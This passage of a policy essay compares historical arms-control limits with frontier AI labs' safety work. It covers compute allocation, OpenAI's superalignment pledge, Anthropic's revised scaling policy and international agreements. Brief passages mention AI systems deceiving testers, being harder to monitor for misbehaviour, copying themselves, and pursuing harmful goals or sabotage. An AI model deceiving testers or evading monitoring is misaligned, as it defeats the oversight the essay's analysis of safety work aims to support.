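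Those six months passed without a new agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December they had not begun negotiating limits. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such limits, points out that the three countries have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control.

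China's growing arsenal makes a new agreement harder, even if the United States, Russia and China all want one. Suppose each wanted at least as many warheads as the other two combined. If the United States had as many as Russia and China combined, and Russia had as many as the United States and China combined, China would have to have none. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so none of the three could have any. They could reach an agreement only if at least one of them accepted less than it wanted, as Japan did in 1922.

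A shortage of money has not produced a new treaty so far. Russia, whose budget was strained by the war in Ukraine, was the side that offered to keep the limits, which would fit the pattern of 1922. But Putin may just have liked the existing balance or wanted to make the United States look unreasonable.

### Which limits lasted?

| Limit | Could rivals see a breach? | Could they reply in kind? | Expected military gain from a breach | Clear line? | Result |
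|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship tonnage | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Lasted from 1922 to 1936 |
| Submarine rules | Usually | Partly, since Germany had less shipping to lose | High | Partly | Broke on the day Britain declared war |
| City bombing | Yes | Yes | High in Britain, lower in Germany | No | Broke within a year |
| Gas in Europe | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Lasted throughout the war |
| Test moratorium | Yes, except for small underground tests | Yes | High | Yes | Lasted less than three years |
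| Germ weapons | No | Not with germ weapons | Uncertain | No | Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start |
| New START | Yes, but less well after 2020 | Yes | Low | Yes | Expired after 15 years |

The limits that lasted longest were clear, and rivals could see violations and credibly threaten to respond. The test moratorium had much the same advantages, but it broke when one side expected to gain a lot from testing. The battleship limits survived for 14 years even though battleships were highly valued, probably because nobody could build one quickly or in secret, so a rival would have had years to respond.

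Scarcity had no consistent effect on restraint. Hunger and lack of time pushed Germany towards unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, but the cost of battleships led rival powers to negotiate naval limits in 1921. Fear of inferiority undermined restraint more consistently, in Japan in the 1930s and on both sides of the Cold War. But Japan had accepted an inferior position in 1922, when it got something in return and could not afford the alternative, an arms race.

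Seven cases are too few to separate these influences. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. Three of the cases also come from the same war between the same two main opponents. Historians tend to study limits that collapsed dramatically or survived against the odds, and may overlook those that nobody wanted to break.

Hindsight also affects the table, because we judge the military value of gas to be low knowing that nobody relied on it. Germany had a nerve gas that its enemies did not know about. If Ambros had told Hitler in 1943 that they did not know, the table might now list gas as a valuable weapon and a broken limit.

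## Does a shortage of computing power squeeze safety work in AI labs?

The leading AI labs have plenty of money but not enough compute, unlike the powers that met in Washington in 1921, which could hardly pay for the battleships they were building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. When a lab gives its safety team more chips, another team usually gets fewer.

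### One pool of chips

A lab uses compute to serve customers, develop stronger models and make its models safer. Safety researchers may have to run a model thousands of times to find out when it misbehaves, and train experimental versions to test remedies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says in an investor video, transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison, that the company both trains and serves Claude on all four major families of chips. But the pool is not perfectly flexible, since hardware leased for one job may suit another badly.

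Labs publish little about how they divide their compute. Gan collects these estimates, which count dollars rather than chips:

| Lab and period | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters on research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% on research and development, at most 38% on paying customers |
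| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% on paying customers |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, and gives the company's own figures. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI itself used about 12%. If research took 70% of Anthropic's total compute, safety work used about 4% of the total.

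The 6% covers one week at one lab, and it depends on what Anthropic's staff labelled as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Without figures for other weeks, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share is shrinking. Safety work can also get more chips even as its share shrinks. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, so if safety's share had halved over that year, the safety budget would still have doubled.

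Serving customers is lucrative for Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, about $2 for every dollar spent on compute. If at most 27% of that compute served paying customers, each dollar of compute spent on them brought in at least $7. Yet Anthropic keeps most of its compute for other uses, and says in its prospectus that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Gan infers that the company values research compute more than the sales it gives up, partly because it wants to stay ahead of rivals. The shortage forces Anthropic to choose between research and sales, but competitive pressure helps explain why so much compute goes to capability research.

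Giving safety work a larger share of compute might cause only a modest delay. Gan's model has an 18-month takeoff period that begins with 5% of compute going to safety. Doubling that share at the expense of capability research would delay the end of the takeoff by less than three weeks, which is short unless a rival is extremely close. But the calculation assumes that halving the compute for capability research slows progress by only about 30%, and the real slowdown could be larger.

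### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the pledge. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though its computing budget never came close to the promised 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

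The wording of the pledge makes these numbers harder to judge. One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, Quartz reported. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount in 2023, while OpenAI's compute kept growing. Suppose the company had 100 units in July 2023 and 300 a year later:

| Reading of the pledge | Compute owed in the second year | Share of the new total |
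|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has | 60 units | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 units | 6.7% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount spread over four years | 5 units | 1.7% |

A team with 1–2% of all compute would have received far less than the first two amounts, but possibly about as much as the third. The repeated refusals suggest that the team, at least, expected more.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. When Leike left, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. That summer Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the company. The 2023 announcement had indeed promised computing power for work on a problem rather than to one team. But "safety efforts" could include content filters that any commercial chatbot needs, and OpenAI published no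 accounts that would let outsiders check.

Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). This fits the budget route, in which a real shortage forces cuts somewhere. But Sutskever, the team's leader, had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Goldman (2024) notes that he seemed to disappear after Altman's return. His part in that attempt may have made it harder for the team to get compute, even if there was no shortage.

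### Bills that fall due anyway

Anthropic blamed the operating loss that Nolan reported for the third quarter of 2026 mainly on expensive short-term compute contracts. Longer contracts offer a steadier supply, but they create a different danger by committing the company to large payments years ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes an amended filing of 10 November that lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this within 12 months of the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It has enough cash for that year, but its obligations up to the end of 2030 average more than $100 billion a year.

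Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But its own customers can leave at any time, Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The three suppliers also sell AI of their own, and Forlini quotes a warning in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

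If demand stays high, every chip is busy and a safety experiment means lost sales or slower research, much as a safety check cost a metal mine more when metal prices rose. If demand falls, Anthropic will have idle chips that it has already paid for, so safety experiments will take almost nothing away from sales or research. But the company could then be short of cash, like the indebted firms whose workers suffered more injuries. It might dismiss safety staff or hurry a release to win customers back, and extra compute would not fix the cash shortage.

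### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how the price of compute affects a race. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance (p), which improves its chance of winning, and safety (s), which is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The formulas are

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

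s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ).

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe, and if θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster.

When compute becomes more expensive, labs buy less of it. They do less safety work, which increases the danger, but they also build weaker AI, which may be easier to make safe. Suppose a lab cuts its compute for both safety and performance to a quarter, and α and β are both ½. The cut in safety compute alone would halve s, and the cut in performance compute halves performance. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel, so s stays at 4 and the chance of avoiding a disaster stays at 80%. If θ is 0.5, s falls to 2.8 and the chance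 falls to 74%. If θ is 1.5, s rises to 5.7 and the chance rises to 85%.

Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical labs, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and it may differ between dangers. It may be low for unreliable answers, because customers want reliable chatbots and much of the work on performance also improves reliability. It could be much higher for deception of testers, because more capable systems are better at it. The same shortage could then make everyday products less reliable and a catastrophe less likely.

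The results change if labs pay different prices for compute. In the model, a big enough subsidy to one lab makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can be careful without losing its lead. A small subsidy can increase the danger, even when it goes to a lab somewhat more cautious than its rivals. A government that wants to help careful labs with cheap compute would therefore need to know how much more careful they are, and might have to give one of them an overwhelming lead.

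### Chinese labs under chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the lab's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The chip shortage is an unusually pure case of material scarcity because it was imposed from outside, for reasons unrelated to how careful the labs were.

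In November 2026 the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has said its next model will be late. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to copy their models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both the chip restrictions and the barriers to distillation.

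The timing of the controls makes it hard to compare these labs' safety work before and after them. The first controls came almost a year before Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, so there were no Chinese frameworks to weaken. The latest rule is only weeks old, and there is no public evidence yet on whether it has changed how Chinese labs test their models.

In the years between, Chinese labs made more formal commitments. In May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed risk framework in July 2025, and that September DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model, eight months after releasing it. So scarcity did not prevent new promises. But Western labs were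 making similar promises at the time, and a signed commitment is weak evidence of how many chips a safety team gets.

Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for its framework, but so did Mistral, a French lab that faced no such controls. Since August 2023, Chinese law, unlike American law, has required companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public to assess their security and register them with the government, which pays particular attention to banned political content. A Chinese lab may therefore test a model extensively for forbidden answers but hardly at all for help with weapons, however many chips it has. Comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic would mix up the effects of scarcity, law and culture.

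A better study would compare Chinese labs with each other. They work under the same laws, but some rent far more compute overseas than others, so the November rule should cut their compute by different amounts. If scarcity reduces safety work, the labs that lost the most compute should run fewer safety tests per model over the next year than those that lost little. Researchers would need to count voluntary tests separately from legally required ones.

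Scarcity might also have weakened restraint in ways that wouldn't show up in a count of tests. Distillation saves compute but breaks American labs' terms of use, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says Chinese developers have long relied on such tactics. A lab with too few chips to serve many customers also has a reason to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so people can run it on their own hardware. The lab then can't withdraw the model if someone finds a danger. But labs with plenty of chips have also published weights, to attract developers, so scarcity is at most part of the explanation.

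### Does a shortage buy time?

A shortage that slows every lab could give safety researchers more time before dangerous models arrive. Some of their work, such as developing theories, writing standards and studying models already in use, needs little compute.

A rough calculation from Gan's numbers suggests that if every lab had half as much compute, the takeoff period would last about 22 months instead of 18. Gan assumes that half of what labs learn about safety at the starting allocation needs no dedicated compute, and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. If the same formula applied to the amount of compute, halving it would slow learning by about 15%. The extra four months would more than make up for this, and labs would finish with about 5% more safety knowledge. But if all safety learning needed dedicated compute, they would finish with 13%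 less. The benefit also disappears if labs protect capability research by taking the whole cut from safety. And a shortage keeps the world at each dangerous stage for longer.

So far, scarce chips have not stopped the leading labs from speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Globaia, METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Progress might have been faster still with unlimited chips, but the shortage has not slowed it much.

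Chip controls mainly slow Chinese labs, which could in principle make American labs more careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team can take more safety precautions when the next team is further behind. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's closest rivals are other American companies, which the controls do not slow. The delay in China may also be temporary. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the curbs give Beijing more reason to speed up work on its own advanced chips, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to return to its earlier pace of growth in 2028.

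## Have AI labs loosened their safety commitments because of competition?

Labs rarely reveal how they divide their chips, but they publish their safety policies, so outsiders can see which promises they have changed and when. Anthropic has the longest record because it published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI.

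### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have matching safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready, as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.

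Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in December 2026, lists changes that both loosened and tightened its commitments.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | A danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
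| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | A threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause | Risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Power for the trust that helps govern Anthropic to request outside reviews |

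Version 2.0 also added a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause had therefore depended on what rivals did for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

Mowshowitz argues that version 3.0 was still a big change. The old exception let Anthropic follow a careless rival across a danger threshold if it would add little to the risk, but the new version lets it cross first. Williams and Freund describe the same change as a lower starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

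Some of the smaller changes came at convenient times. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outsiders getting around its safeguards. Until February 2026, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of that. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the policy did not require.

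### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this wording and separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry.

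One addition was a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and Anthropic promised to report whether it met them. One goal was to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early.

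Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In each report, it must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and the trust must both approve the report.

Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that AI which only keeps progress from slowing does not count. For example, if progress would have halved without AI tools but the tools kept it at its old speed, AI would have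 doubled the pace of research without meeting the threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That seems close to the threshold, so the exact wording may soon matter.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
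| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may be the most likely situation. The second promise is especially easy to avoid because it applies only if every rival makes a strong case for safety. If there were four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four would is only 41%. In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but that is a statement of intent rather than a promise.

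### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the argument against Anthropic pausing with a guess that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, which would fall to 10% if it paused. The chance of disaster would then be 30% without a pause (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40%) and 38% with one (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40%).

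This assumes the rivals carry on as before. If the pause led them to slow down enough to cut their own risk from 40% to 30%, the chance of disaster would be 29%, slightly lower than with no pause. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down when one lab almost stops, and the risk falls substantially. But Gan's three labs are equally careful, so the model leaves out Anthropic's main worry.

The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. Every lab can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

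### The critics

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promise, but should still be held accountable for breaking it. People had chosen where to work and whom to support partly because of the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, but Habryka says staff often dismissed people who worried about this.

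One of these staff, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, defended the original policy by pointing out that it required Anthropic to set the conditions for the next possible pause before reaching the level called ASL-3. Anthropic gave up that kind of advance commitment in March 2025, two months before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

Broken promises can also make future agreements harder to reach, because a lab that has abandoned a well-known promise is harder to trust. This is a problem when each lab will be careful only if it trusts its rivals enough.

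Williams and Freund are more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But they think Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. They also think that without more outside review, the company will be "grading its own homework", and they fear other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent.

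*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

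The signatories disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed up AI. Some lead other technology companies. Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" describes it poorly, though the word fits the amended footnote of May 2025 better. The statement is good evidence that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but it contains no evidence about why the company changed its policy.

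### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had no exception for what rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to make sure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

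Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already had a looser condition in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic drew much the same distinction between what it recommended for the industry and what it would do itself. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not promise to disclose when it relied on this condition, so outsiders might never know if it did.

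By April 2025, all three labs had policies that let them relax their safety commitments if their rivals were less careful. They may have copied each other or responded separately to the same pressure. Either way, a flaw specific to Anthropic's policy can't explain why all three did this.

### Testing, staff and releases

A lab can loosen its safety practices without changing its policy, for example by testing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with the six months one tester had for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but testers can miss dangers that take weeks to discover.

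Anthropic's move from three-month to six-month intervals between rounds of tests is better documented but harder to interpret. The company had finished one round three days late and said that the old schedule led to rushed work. A longer interval gives testers more time for each round, but it also gives a model more time to improve before the next one. The claim that labs have cut evaluation times by 40 to 60% has no primary source, so it deserves no weight.

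Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 amid concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misbehaviour. Both releases are consistent with competitive pressure, but neither is strong evidence of it, since companies also hurry for other reasons.

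Anthropic has recently increased its safety staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These numbers come from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some cautious people have left, including the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September over the risk of human extinction. If many more left, the company could become less cautious because fewer cautious people would remain.

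Competition for staff can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. The approach also works only for practices that recruits know and care about.

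### What has restraint cost?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

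The delay had no obvious effect on Anthropic's income. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, although it might have grown even faster with a wider release. Anthropic may have had unusually little to lose by waiting. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, so few rivals could have offered customers something similar. Anthropic was also short of compute and could not have served many more customers, so scarcity may have made it easier to hold the model back.

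In November Anthropic announced several further delays. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, and limited its own employees' use of one model. Amodei called such delays "costly" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that it could last longer.

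If Gan's numbers are right, a lab loses 2.75% of what it stands to gain for each month it delays alone. A six-week delay would cost about 4%, or nearly $60 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news. They may also have thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, or that it wouldn't slow the company much.

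Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the pause was a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Anthropic could use the spare chips for other research during the pause. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Whether the six-week pause meets that condition depends on what the company would have done otherwise.

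### Is competition the cause?

Competition is only one possible explanation for the weaker promises.

| Main cause | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Competition | Labs promise more if rivals must do the same, and hold back more when they are ahead |
| Weak regulation | Labs keep practices that the law requires and drop others |
| Vague thresholds | Labs rewrite the definitions even if they have no rivals |
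| Government pressure | Labs drop what officials object to, soon after they object |
| Changed beliefs about risk | Labs describe the dangers as smaller than before |

Changed beliefs about risk explain some of the smaller revisions. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model with some ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not need the stricter safeguards the company had planned. But changed beliefs do not explain the end of the promise to pause, since Amodei still thinks the danger is serious enough to call this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

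Vague thresholds made risks hard for Anthropic to judge, but they did not force it to drop the promise. Anthropic wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. When it was unsure about biological risks, however, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, at what it called a reasonable cost.

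The safeguards for more dangerous models would be much harder to build. Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND, which reported that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A lab with no rivals could wait until it was possible, even if that took years. The difficulty therefore mattered so much partly because Anthropic had competitors.

Pressure from the US government is a less likely explanation. In late February 2026, the same week that Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, it refused to remove limits on military uses of Claude, despite pressure from the Department of War. If Anthropic had been giving in to the government, it would probably have removed those limits first.

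Weak regulation fits the evidence better. Anthropic blamed the "anti-regulatory political climate" for part of the change. It expanded its risk reporting, which Williams and Freund say broadly matches what California and the European Union expect, and dropped a promise to pause that no law required. But regulation matters here largely because it also binds rivals, so its effect is hard to separate from that of competition. The timing doesn't separate them either, because Anthropic broadened its exception for rivals before President Trump's election in November 2024 but two weeks after California's governor had vetoed a strict AI safety bill.

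Lack of money is an unlikely cause, since Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks before version 3.0. It had not fallen behind either, and in April Mowshowitz described it as arguably in the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even a leader takes fewer precautions if a rival is close enough to overtake it.

The strongest evidence for competition is the gap between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants every lab to do. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a lab can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that the period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own. Amodei's beliefs about the danger are the same in both cases, so changed beliefs can't explain the difference. Competition explains it well, because a company that waits alone could lose its lead, but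 if every lab has to wait, their relative positions stay much the same.

The shorter wait may have other explanations. Anthropic calls it an experiment, so it may just be starting small. Some critics would say that it is easy to propose a strict rule that Congress may never pass. If Congress did take up the proposal, Anthropic's lobbying would be a good test of whether competition explains the shorter wait. If Anthropic waited less than it wanted only because of its rivals, it should push for the full 60 to 90 days.

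## What kinds of agreement can hold while companies and countries race?

If Anthropic's waiting period is shorter than it would like because of competition, an agreement that also binds its rivals would make Anthropic more careful. Since 2024, companies and governments have made five main attempts to go beyond one company's policy or one American state's law.

| Agreement | Who must comply | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty |
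|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Six American companies | Set up controls and audits | Auditors the companies appoint | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Allow some outside testing and share alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | None |
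| UN framework, proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet | Not yet written | Independent overseers, if countries agree | None yet |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Companies offering such models in the EU | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | European Commission | Fines and restricted access to the market |

In Seoul, the companies promised to say by February 2025 which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. About a dozen have published frameworks, but some of the others missed the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety documentation. Google said it was keeping its promises.

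The Seoul promise made no exception for careless rivals, but by April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written one into their policies. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may change them, but in that case the promise never restrained it much.

The Paris Call has the support of more governments but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

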